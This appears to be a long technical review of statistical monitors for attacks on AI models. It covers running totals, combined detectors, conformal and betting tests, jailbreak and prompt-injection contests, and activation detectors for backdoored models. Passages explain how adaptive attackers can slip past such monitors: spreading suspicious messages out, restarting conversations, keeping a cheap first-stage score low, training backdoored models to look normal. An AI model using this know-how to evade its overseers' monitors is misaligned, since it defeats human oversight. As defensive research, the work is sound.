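In a conversation, each message may be only slightly suspicious. The running total that Urbina and colleagues used on a water tank is one way to add up such evidence. It is a form of the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. In its standard form, the rule is

new G = max(0, G + ℓ)

where ℓ is the logarithm of how much more probable the latest observation is in an attack than in normal use. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold.

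Suppose a classifier marks 60% of messages in attacks and 20% of normal messages as suspicious. A suspicious message adds log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, to G, and any other message adds log(0.4/0.8), or −0.69. On average, G rises by 0.38 per message during an attack and falls by 0.33 per message in normal use, though never below zero. With a threshold of 3, three suspicious messages in a row raise an alarm. If an attack continues long enough, it raises an alarm after about seven messages on average.

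No detector can be both very fast and very quiet. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that there is a lower limit on the delay, which the cumulative sum approaches. When false alarms are rare, the limit is roughly

delay ≈ log(messages between false alarms) / (average evidence per attack message)

In this example, at one false alarm per 10,000 messages, detection takes about 24 messages (9.2 / 0.38), and many attacks are over by then.

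The same rule works on the tokens of a prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds up the model's uncertainty about each token, so it takes a sustained rise, not a single surprising word, to trigger an alarm. The point where the total last rose above zero also indicates where the attacker's text begins.

A defender monitoring conversations has to decide what counts as normal. *SafeDream* (2026) converts each turn's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average from normal conversations. But if the defender subtracts exactly the average, nothing pulls the running total down in normal use. Chance variation then makes it drift up from zero, and a long enough harmless conversation will trigger an alarm. Subtracting slightly more prevents most of these false alarms but makes weak attacks harder to detect. *Amplify, Don't Create*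 (2026) uses the median score of normal events in a monitor for slow prompt injections, and states that the monitor has no calibrated false alarm rate.

### The audit of 6,000 conversations

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested the cumulative sum on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using attacks that spread a harmful request over four turns. The attacks succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations (42.1%), and the monitor raised an alarm in 829 of the 6,000 (13.8%).

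The monitor raised most of its alarms in conversations without a successful attack. It flagged 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so a flagged conversation was slightly less likely than an unflagged one to contain a successful attack. It flagged 26.8% of conversations with Gemma 4, where 21.0% of attacks succeeded, but only 12.7% of those with DeepSeek-R1, where 75.7% succeeded.

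Pratap and colleagues call the 15.1% a false positive rate, but they counted every conversation without a successful attack as clean, and some of these were probably failed attacks. Blatant attacks may be easier both to detect and for the model to refuse, in which case some of the false positives would be real attacks that failed. The 15.1% therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users.

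A clearer explanation for the low detection rate is that a cumulative sum only works if scores are higher during an attack than in normal use, and each message in these attacks looked harmless. A chemistry student might ask what nitric acid is used for, and the purpose of the question may only become clear several turns later. In the worked example, suppose the attacker words the messages so that the classifier marks only 20% of them, the same as for normal messages. The monitor then raises an alarm in 1.4% of four-turn attacks, the same rate as in normal four-turn conversations.

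The audit is weaker evidence against monitoring conversations in general. The original design for this kind of monitor judges the whole conversation so far after each turn. It stopped 93% of attacks on its own benchmark, though the individual steps there were more suspicious than in the audit. The design did not specify how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues chose the cumulative sum and applied it to a score for each turn. A keyword search produced the scores for half of their records and a language model produced the rest, but they did not report the two separately. A keyword search misses paraphrased requests, so the language model may have done better than the combined figure suggests. However, the attackers did not know about the monitor and did not try to evade it.

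A cumulative sum also has little time to build up over four turns. Even with the good classifier in the worked example, which marks 60% of attack messages, the monitor would catch only 30% of attacks within four turns. Monitors of agents face a similar limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A monitor tuned to a particular attack rate stopped 31 of 48 four-task runs, after 2.68 tasks on average, and the other 17 ended before it raised an alarm. In a separate set of 50 eight-task runs, 33 ended without an alarm.

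An adaptive attacker can exploit the rule even in a long conversation. In the worked example, two messages that the classifier leaves unmarked cancel one that it marks, so an attacker who sends two unmarked messages after each marked one never pushes G above 1.10. This triples the length of the conversation, which matters little to someone who automates the attack. Opening a new conversation takes even less effort and resets the total to zero, unless the defender links conversations, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does.

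## How are several signals combined into one alarm?

A running total adds up one signal over many messages. A defender who monitors requests, activations and trajectories has several signals and must combine them into one decision. The table compares six ways of doing this against a single signal at the same threshold.

| Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | What an attacker who knows the rule can do |
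|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any signal fires | Fewer | More | Keep every signal just below its threshold |
| Flag only if all signals fire | More | Fewer | Make one signal look normal |
| Average the scores | Fewer if the attack moves many signals, more if it moves one | Fewer from single odd readings | Offset a high score with low ones |
| Combine p-values | Fewer if many signals are slightly unusual | More than intended if the signals overlap | Keep most p-values large |
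| Score the signals jointly | Fewer if the attack breaks the usual relation between signals | More if the reference is too small to show that relation | Search for inputs with a normal joint score |
| Pass doubtful cases to a costlier monitor | More | Fewer | Get past the cheap monitor |

### Any, all or the average

Suppose four independent monitors each have a false positive rate of 1%. If the defender flags a request whenever any of them fires, the total false positive rate is 1 − 0.99⁴, about 3.9%. A service with a million requests a day would get about 39,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 from a single monitor. To keep the total at 1%, the defender has to cut each monitor's rate to about 0.25%, which makes each monitor miss more attacks.

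If all four signals have to fire, the false positive rate falls to 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The defender can then loosen the thresholds until each signal flags 31.6% of normal requests and still keep the combined false positive rate at 1%.

A fair comparison therefore gives every rule the same total. In the next table the total is 1%, and each signal follows a bell curve around its normal average. One attack moves all four signals by one standard deviation, and the other moves a single signal by four standard deviations.

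| Rule | Catches the attack on all four signals | Catches the attack on one signal |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 9% | 95% if it is the right signal, 1% if not |
| Any of four | 13% | 88% |
| All four | 24% | 3% |
| Average of four | 37% | 37% |

Averaging works best against an attack that leaves weak traces in every signal, while the any-signal rule works best when at least one trace is strong. An adaptive attacker will try to produce whichever pattern the rule handles badly. If the rule is averaging, an attacker who cannot hide a reading of +4 in one signal can push the other three down to −1.33, which brings the average back to zero. Under the any-signal rule, low readings cannot cancel a high one. Requiring all signals to fire is the riskiest choice, because the attacker then needs to fool only the weakest monitor.

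*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) combined two monitors on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. One monitor used features of the model's activations, and the other parsed the sentence with a fixed rule. The activation monitor gave false alarms on 1% of familiar sentences and 3–4% of unfamiliar ones. The parser gave none, so requiring both to fire removed all the false alarms, and it did so without missing anything. Raising an alarm when either fired was no better than using the activation monitor alone.

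Munigety then estimated the cost of each rule in a customer-service system:

cost per case = π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

where π is the share of cases with an error. The assumptions were $50 per miss, $0.42 per false alarm, an error in 2% of cases and a parser that fails 5% of the time. Requiring both monitors then caught at most 94% of errors. The activation monitor alone, with a high threshold, caught 99% and was the cheapest option. When errors made up 20% of cases, flagging on either monitor became cheapest. Munigety also concludes that requiring both is best when misses are very expensive compared with false alarms, but the formula implies the opposite, because that rule misses the most.

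### Fisher's method

Averaging only makes sense for scores on a common scale, and p-values provide one. The statistician Ronald Fisher published a way to combine them in 1925. For k p-values, his statistic is

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

If the behaviour is normal and the signals are independent, X follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For four p-values with product P, the combined p-value works out as

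P × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln P

If all four p-values are 0.06, none would trigger an alarm at the usual 5% level. Their product is 0.000013, L is 11.25 and the bracket is about 313, so the combined p-value is 0.004. Four unremarkable readings can therefore be strong evidence together. The product has to be multiplied by the bracket because the product of four ordinary p-values is also small.

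This only works if the readings are independent. If the four monitors are copies of one another, the other three add no information to the first reading of 0.06, and the evidence stays at 0.06. Signals from one model are usually partly correlated.

*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) studies rules that remain valid however the signals depend on each other. The table shows some of these rules applied to the four readings of 0.06 and to a case with one strong reading.

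| Combined p-value | Four readings of 0.06 | One of 0.001, three of 0.5 | Valid if signals overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 0.004 | 0.021 | No |
| 4 × the smallest (Bonferroni) | 0.24 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 2 × the average | 0.12 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 2.32 × the harmonic mean | 0.14 | 0.009 | Yes |
| The largest | 0.06 | 0.5 | Yes |

The Bonferroni method is the any-signal rule in another form, and taking the largest p-value amounts to requiring all signals to fire. No rule that is valid for every kind of overlap can give less than 0.06 in the first column, because the four readings might be copies of each other. The defender has to choose the rule in advance, since trying all five and reporting the smallest result will raise too many false alarms.

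### Joint scores and second opinions

A defender who knows how the signals normally vary together can do better than assuming independence or allowing for any overlap. In the section on activations, two signals with a correlation of 0.9 gave readings of (2, 2) for request A and (2, −2) for request B. Each reading has a two-sided p-value of 0.046, so Fisher's method, which treats the signals as independent, gives both requests a combined p-value of 0.015. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation into account, gives A a p-value of 0.12 and B one of practically zero. Fisher's method therefore overstates the evidence against A and greatly understates it against B.

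Joint scoring requires enough normal data to estimate these relations. It also still produces a single score that an attacker can target, as happened with Yun and colleagues' image detector.

Sending only doubtful cases to a more expensive monitor reduces both cost and false alarms. Suppose a cheap monitor forwards 95% of attacks and 5% of normal requests, and the expensive monitor then flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the normal requests it receives. If a million requests include 100 attacks, the expensive monitor checks about 50,000 requests, catches about 86 attacks and raises about 500 false alarms. About 15% of its alarms are real, compared with 0.9% if it checked every request. The improvement is smaller if both monitors tend to flag the same harmless requests.

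Running a compute-intensive monitor only on what a lighter one flags saves compute, but any attack the lighter monitor misses never reaches the second one. Bayoumi and colleagues abandoned their first-stage classifier for this reason.

### Conformal p-values

All these calculations assume that the p-values are correct, but nobody knows the exact distribution of a neural network's anomaly scores. Conformal p-values avoid the problem by ranking a new case among reference cases:

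p = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of reference cases. If four of 999 normal requests score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new request is also normal and comes from the same source, every rank is equally likely, apart from ties, so the chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less is at most 0.5%. This holds for any score, however badly designed. A bad score still misses attacks, but it doesn't raise more false alarms than the defender has allowed for.

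The score can itself combine several signals. Instead of using the chi-squared distribution, a defender can compute Fisher's X for every reference request and rank the new request's X among them. If the four signals are copies of one another and each gives the new request a p-value of 0.06, about 6% of the reference requests will have an X at least as large, so the combined p-value will correctly be about 0.06.

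The method needs a lot of reference data when false alarms have to be rare, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of normal examples. With the 200 normal examples in Min and colleagues' detector, no request could get a p-value below about 0.5%. In the earlier example, half the alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 0.009%. Reaching that rate requires more than 11,000 normal examples.

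Sharing one reference also causes trouble when the defender combines p-values from many requests. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, showed that these p-values are slightly correlated. If the reference happens to contain unusually low scores, every new request looks a little too suspicious. The effect on one request is tiny, but it adds up. For a Fisher test set to 5%, the true false positive rate in large samples is the chance that a standard bell-curve value exceeds

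1.645 / √(1 + m/n)

where m is the number of new requests. When the batch is three times as large as the reference, this is 20.5%. For a window of 1,500 requests and a reference of 200, it would be about 29%. The correction, which *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) sets out, is to raise the threshold. X averages 2m in normal operation, and the defender multiplies the threshold's distance from 2m by √(1 + m/n). For a batch three times the size of the reference, that doubles the distance.

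### Why an hourly test eventually gives a false alarm

Monitors run continuously, so false alarms accumulate even if each test's p-value is correct. Suppose the defender tests new traffic every hour with a false positive rate of 1%. The chance of at least one false alarm after n hours is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 21% after a day, 82% after a week and 99.9% after 30 days. With a stricter rate of 0.1%, the chance still passes 50% after 29 days, and any fixed false positive rate above zero eventually brings it close to 100%.

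Retesting data as it accumulates has a similar effect. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. In 1954 the statistician Frank Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Despite these warnings, 56% of psychologists in an anonymous survey of over 2,000 admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

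### Betting against normal behaviour

Test martingales solve this problem by treating the monitor as a gambler. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each request arrives, bets on that request's p-value. In normal operation all p-values are equally likely, so if the bets are fair, the gambler's expected capital stays at $1. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value.

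One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.06 multiplies it by 1.44 and a p-value of 0.94 by 0.56, and the average over all p-values is exactly 1. Thirteen p-values of 0.06 in a row would turn $1 into $114. The defender raises an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold c, and Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the risk:

P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

With a threshold of $100, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs. If 2% of gamblers who each started a fair game with $1 could reach $100 and then stopped, their money alone would average $2 across all the gamblers. That is impossible because a fair game keeps the average at $1.

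The inequality requires each bet to be fair given what has happened so far, and p-values from a fixed reference don't quite ensure this because they are correlated. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) describes a version in which each new observation joins the reference and a random number breaks ties, which makes the p-values independent in normal operation. But an attacker's requests also join the reference, and Liu and colleagues found that even a small share of attack requests there can hide later ones.

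Betting also makes it simple to combine signals. Suppose four gamblers bet on four signals with $0.25 each and the defender monitors their total capital. If every signal keeps giving p-values of 0.06, the total passes $100 after 13 requests, the same as for one gambler with $1. If only one signal does so and the other three gamblers lose everything, it takes 17 requests. The guarantee holds even if the signals are correlated, as long as the defender sets the stakes in advance. If the signals are independent, the defender can multiply the gains instead of adding up the capital. Each request then multiplies the capital by 1.44⁴, or 4.3, and the alarm comes after four requests.

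The gambler's capital is an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 in normal operation. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), even the best rules for combining p-values have to use e-values when it is unknown how the p-values depend on each other.

### The price of never giving a false alarm

A test that keeps betting against normal behaviour slowly loses its capital while behaviour stays normal. Vovk illustrates this with a martingale on 9,298 handwritten digits. In their original order, the later digits differ from the earlier ones, and the capital grew from 1 to 4.71 × 10¹⁸. After shuffling, which removes any such change, it fell from 1 to 0.0142. It would then have to grow about 7,000-fold to reach a threshold of 100, so an attack that starts after a long quiet period takes longer to detect.

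The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by adding a fresh dollar before every observation:

new R = (R + 1) × (factor by which the latest bet multiplies the capital)

It raises an alarm when R reaches c. In normal operation, the expected number of observations before the first false alarm is at least c. Vovk shows that the cumulative sum has the same guarantee when it uses bets of this kind. This guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality, since false alarms will eventually happen, but it suits a service that runs for years. To average at most one false alarm a week with a million requests a day, the defender would set c to seven million.

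When monitoring has a known end, as with an agent that may take at most 50 steps, the defender can also lower the threshold while keeping the stronger guarantee. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a threshold below 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. The guarantee may fail if monitoring continues past that end.

A simpler method may be good enough for short runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* sets one threshold using complete, labelled runs, so the false alarm rate accounts for the repeated checks. In tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, this method was competitive with monitors based on betting and raised alarms earlier, though the betting monitors sometimes caught more failures. The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of method. On mathematics, with a target false alarm rate of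 30%, monitors that used a separate checking model caught over 90% of wrong answers, while those that used the answering model's own confidence caught about half.

The cumulative sum did poorly in Pratap and colleagues' audit because the signal it added up did not rise during attacks, and no method of adding up evidence can compensate for that.

### WATCH: separating harmless changes from harmful ones

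An ordinary test martingale raises an alarm at any lasting change that affects its score, including harmless ones such as a change in who uses the service. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to ignore changes that leave a model's predictions reliable. The paper's example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predictions may remain reliable if the patients become somewhat younger, but they may fail if the patients become much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children.

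WATCH runs two martingales, one to test whether the inputs have changed and another to test whether the model's errors are larger than expected. When the first detects a change, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and reweights the reference to match.

Suppose the reference contains 80 younger and 20 older patients, and half the new patients are older. To account for this change in age, WATCH gives each older reference patient a weight of 2.5 and each younger one 0.625, which keeps the total at 100. If the newest patient is older, and four reference patients, all older, had errors at least as large, the weighting raises the p-value from about 5% to about 12%, making the error less surprising.

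| Have the inputs changed? | Are errors still unusual after reweighting? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Harmless change, no alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Change too extreme to adapt to |
| No | Yes | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed |

The last row describes the change that all four monitors in Solozobov's loan study missed. WATCH can detect this change because it uses the true outcomes.

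On medical spending data with a harmless change in the population, an ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. In a test on small photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for slight brightening but did when 70% of the images had the strongest distortion. With the chance of ever giving a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations on three datasets, while a method that tested the error rate directly took 537, 603 and 803. Most of this difference disappeared when both methods used the weaker guarantee on the average time between false alarms. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the other method took 111, 154 and 193.

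Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their main theorem by adding a missing condition, that a change may depend on which observations came before but not on their order. They state that their experiments are unaffected. The condition would be a problem for consecutive messages in a conversation, where order matters, so a defender would do better to treat each conversation as one observation.

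None of the tests involved an attacker. "Harmless" here means that the model's errors are no larger than expected. A jailbreak can meet that definition if nobody labels its answer as harmful. Unlike sepsis cases, which are eventually diagnosed, most chatbot answers never get a reliable label.

### A new attack or a familiar one?

A defender who already knows several kinds of attack may want an alarm only when a new kind appears. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for this. The paper defines a source as one attack method used against one model. The null hypothesis is that the current prompts come from one of the known sources.

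The detector raises an alarm only if the prompts are unusual for every known source. The usual way of combining p-values, the Bonferroni method, can raise alarms for familiar attacks. Suppose the prompts come from known source A and have a p-value of 0.5 against A and 0.001 against known source B. Bonferroni doubles the smaller p-value to get 0.002 and raises an alarm.

For each prompt, the detector reduces the model's activations to at most 32 numbers, measures the Mahalanobis distance to each known source and converts each distance to a conformal p-value. One version, Persist-3, averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each source and takes the smallest average, which belongs to the source that fits best. It raises an alarm if this number stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, so each decision depends only on the last 12 prompts. The other version, SR-DKW, uses the Shiryaev–Roberts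 procedure to accumulate evidence over the whole stream.

Qian and colleagues tested both on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and eleven attack methods, treating each method in turn as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and could change source halfway through.

| Detector | Alarms with one known source | Alarms after a switch between known sources | New sources detected |
|---|---|---|---|
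| Persist-3 | 0 of 1,835 streams | 0.6% | 45.8% |
| SR-DKW | 0 of 1,835 streams | 0.3% | 64.8% |
| SR-DKW, last ten prompts only | Not reported | 0.3% | 37.7% |

Both versions almost never raised an alarm at a switch between known attacks, but they missed many new ones. Longer memory clearly helped SR-DKW. The main difficulty was that some new attacks resembled known ones. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the new attack's distance from its nearest known source. In a replay of recorded attacks, Qian and colleagues added the detectors to existing safeguards and caught a further 7 to 10% of the attacks that had originally succeeded.

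The streams contained only attack prompts, so something else would first have to separate these from ordinary traffic. An adaptive attacker could also design a new method whose activations resemble those of a known one, or mix new and known attacks. Qian and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately did either, but detection by Persist-3 fell when the source changed again within 12 prompts, especially when known attacks interrupted the new one.

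## Does watching the whole system catch more than the best single measure?

In theory, several weak signals can add up to strong evidence. It is harder to show that this works in a real monitor, because a combination can look better than its parts for reasons that have little to do with the signals.

The most common reason a combination of monitors seems to catch more attacks than the best single monitor is that it raises more false alarms. If one monitor catches 90% of attacks, adding a second that flags 5% of requests at random would raise this to 90.5% when a flag from either monitor counts. The combination and the single monitor should therefore be compared at the same false positive rate.

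The whole system should be compared with the best single detector, since a defender who has four detectors can always run just one. This comparison gives the single detector an advantage, because researchers identify the best one after the attacks, while a defender has to choose beforehand.

The attackers should also design their attacks against the combined monitors. An attack designed against one monitor, or against none, may set off another by accident, so the replay of Shade's attacks on Beam probably overstated how well the probe works. Each of the main published tests meets at most two of these conditions.

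### Reading the text and the activations

Anthropic has some of the best evidence that two kinds of signal can beat one at the same false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the company's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One part is a text classifier, a small language model that Anthropic trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". The other is a linear probe on Claude's activations.

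The text classifier checks the user's message and Claude's reply together as Claude writes the reply. An earlier version used separate classifiers for the message and the reply, and attackers found ways to evade both. Some hid fragments of a forbidden question throughout a long piece of code. Others had the model answer in code words, which the reply classifier couldn't recognize as harmful without seeing the question.

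The probe combines activations from all of Claude's layers into a score at every token. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to classify the exchange partway through. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight to the highest averages, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

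The comparison used about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers, none of whom had contributed to the training data. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public collection. An attack succeeded if the answer was harmful and the monitor never flagged it. The success rate against the probe alone was about 1.4%, almost as low as against the text classifier alone. Averaging the two monitors' scores brought the success rate well below that of either one. Combining the text classifier with the probe also worked better than combining it with a second text classifier, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of the first classifier.

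This test compared a weighted average of two measures with the best single measure at equal false positive rates. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, but this probably helped only a little, because equal weights did almost as well. However, the recorded attackers had never faced the two measures together.

Google DeepMind found a similar division of strengths when it looked for hacking requests to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify each request.

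| Kind of input | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
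| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than the language model, but twice as many attacks disguised as stories. To combine their strengths, Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade accepts a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between.

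The weighted error rate used to judge the results counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe's rate was 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.04%. The cascade's was lower than both, and it consulted the language model on about 8% of cases, or about 3% according to an appendix. It cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case.

A cascade can make fewer mistakes than either of its parts if the probe's mistakes are concentrated among the cases where it is unsure. Suppose the probe makes 26 mistakes in 1,000 cases, 16 of them among the 80 cases with middling scores. The language model makes 20 mistakes in the same 1,000 cases, but only six among those 80. The cascade uses the language model for those 80 cases and the probe for the rest, so it makes six mistakes on the 80 and ten on the others, for a total of 16.

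The gain in accuracy at Google DeepMind is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The saving in cost is much better established. Much of the uncertainty about accuracy comes from training. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, so another 100 runs might have produced a better or worse probe. They also used the test results to choose the best share of cases to forward, which gave the combined system an advantage that neither part had on its own.

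### Attackers who face the combination

Anthropic also tested its combination against people who were trying to defeat it. In the version for live use, the probe scores every exchange and forwards about 5.5% of them to the text classifier. The final score for these is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

In December 2025, the company ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The system flagged 0.05% of requests and used about a fortieth as much computing power as the single text classifier for whole exchanges.

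Anthropic then offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get past the safeguards. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attackers found one such method, but none that worked on all eight questions. The table compares these results with those for the company's earlier systems.

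| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

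The system with the probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the numbers are too small to show that it is safer than the earlier system. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The system with the probe also refused slightly more real traffic and protected a different model. The contest therefore supports only the narrower claim that adding the probe cut compute to an eighth with no visible loss of protection.

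Contest participants can also miss attacks that a stronger attacker would find. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

An attacker can defeat a cascade by keeping the probe's score so low that the second monitor never runs. Anthropic made this difficult by setting the probe's threshold low enough to forward about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally flags.

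Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their test set includes attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories, with a single attempt at each. In a separate experiment, they gave the attacking model ten turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. It did no better than ten independent first attempts. This resembles the result for Bayoumi and colleagues' blind attacker, which got most of its gains from repetition, but the attacking model may also have been bad at using feedback.

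The most open test of a combination of measures is a public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Participants tried to hijack a simulated email assistant by sending it a message that would make it send an email its user had not asked for. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

The organisers explained how each defence worked. After every attempt, they told the attacker whether a defence had flagged the message and how far the attack had got. They kept some details secret, such as the assistant's instructions and the exact name of its email tool.

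One of the defences was TaskTracker, a detector that compares a language model's activations before and after the model reads the incoming email, and applies a linear probe to the difference. Certain large changes suggest that the email has given the model a new task. The other detectors were a text classifier and a language-model judge instructed to look for injected commands. The full set of defences also included spotlighting, which marks the email's text as data.

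The first results column in the table below shows the share of teams that beat each defence when they tried to steal a figure from another email through an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini. The next two columns show how many recorded attacks each detector caught in a later replay, counting only attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. The last column comes from a test on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

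| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attacks caught, first phase | Attacks caught, second phase | Ordinary emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker, reading Phi-3 | 44.0% | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker, reading Phi-3.5 MoE | – | 94.9% | 99.1% | – |
| TaskTracker, reading Phi-4 | – | 88.1% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
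| All together | 16.6% | 99.8% | – | 10.0% |

The live result is more valuable because these attackers knew about the full set of defences and had to beat all of it at once. About half as many teams beat the full set as beat the judge, the best single defence. In the second phase, after the organisers strengthened the defences, no team beat the full set protecting GPT-4o-mini. A leaderboard shows that three teams beat the judge alone on one of that phase's levels.

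The full set wrongly flagged twice as many ordinary emails as the judge, though, and a judge set to flag more emails might also have stopped more teams. Chance could also explain the gap. If about 20 teams attempted each version, roughly six would have succeeded against the judge and three against the full set.

On the recorded attacks, the full set was barely better than the judge. At the rates in the table, if a million emails included 1,000 attacks, the judge would catch 994 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms. The full set would catch 998 and raise about 100,000, and few defenders would accept that many more false alarms to stop four more attacks.

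A smaller combination of detectors would probably be a better trade-off. The judge and the text classifier together caught 99.6% of the first-phase attacks, so the classifier found about a third of those the judge had missed. The classifier was the weakest detector overall, but it flagged none of the Enron emails, so adding it to the judge should cause almost no extra false alarms.

The second phase provides a better argument for keeping several detectors. The judge's detection rate fell to 96.5%, while the version of TaskTracker that reads Phi-4 caught 99.8%. A defender who had kept only the judge because of the first-phase results would have missed about 129 of the 3,688 later attacks, compared with about seven for TaskTracker. Here, the main benefit of combining detectors was protection against choosing the wrong single measure.

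The judge's 99.4% detection rate can also mislead. It covers attacks from the whole contest, many of which had targeted other defences, and it counts each message separately, even though teams could keep trying. Teams that eventually beat the judge had failed 506 times on average, compared with 159 times for TaskTracker and 89 for the text classifier.

Evading the detectors may also have weakened the attacks. In the first phase, the assistant called its email tool for about 19% of the messages that a defence had flagged, but only 4% of those that passed. But part of this gap exists because participants also sent harmless messages to study the defences.

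### Several detectors on the same activations

Some combinations apply several detectors to only one kind of signal. *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) did this for backdoors in two open models. Its four detectors were the Mahalanobis distance, principal component analysis (PCA), an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder. PCA rebuilds the input from the few directions in which normal data vary most, and a variational autoencoder adds randomness to the compressed version of the input. The combination raised an alarm if any of the four detectors did.

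The researchers then trained the backdoored models to make their activity look normal even when the trigger was present. One version of this training targeted the autoencoder, and the other did not target a particular detector. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that each detector caught. Chaudhary and Barez call this accuracy, but it doesn't account for false alarms.

| Signal and model | Evasion | PCA | Variational autoencoder | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | Any of the four |
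|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, Llama-2 | None | 93% | 35% | 91% | 78% | 97% |
| Attention, Llama-2 | General | 94% | 45% | 83% | 54% | 96% |
| Attention, Llama-2 | Autoencoder | 93% | 83% | 91% | 83% | 99% |
| Attention, Llama-3 | None | 19% | 3% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention, Llama-3 | General | 96% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention, Llama-3 | Autoencoder | 6% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
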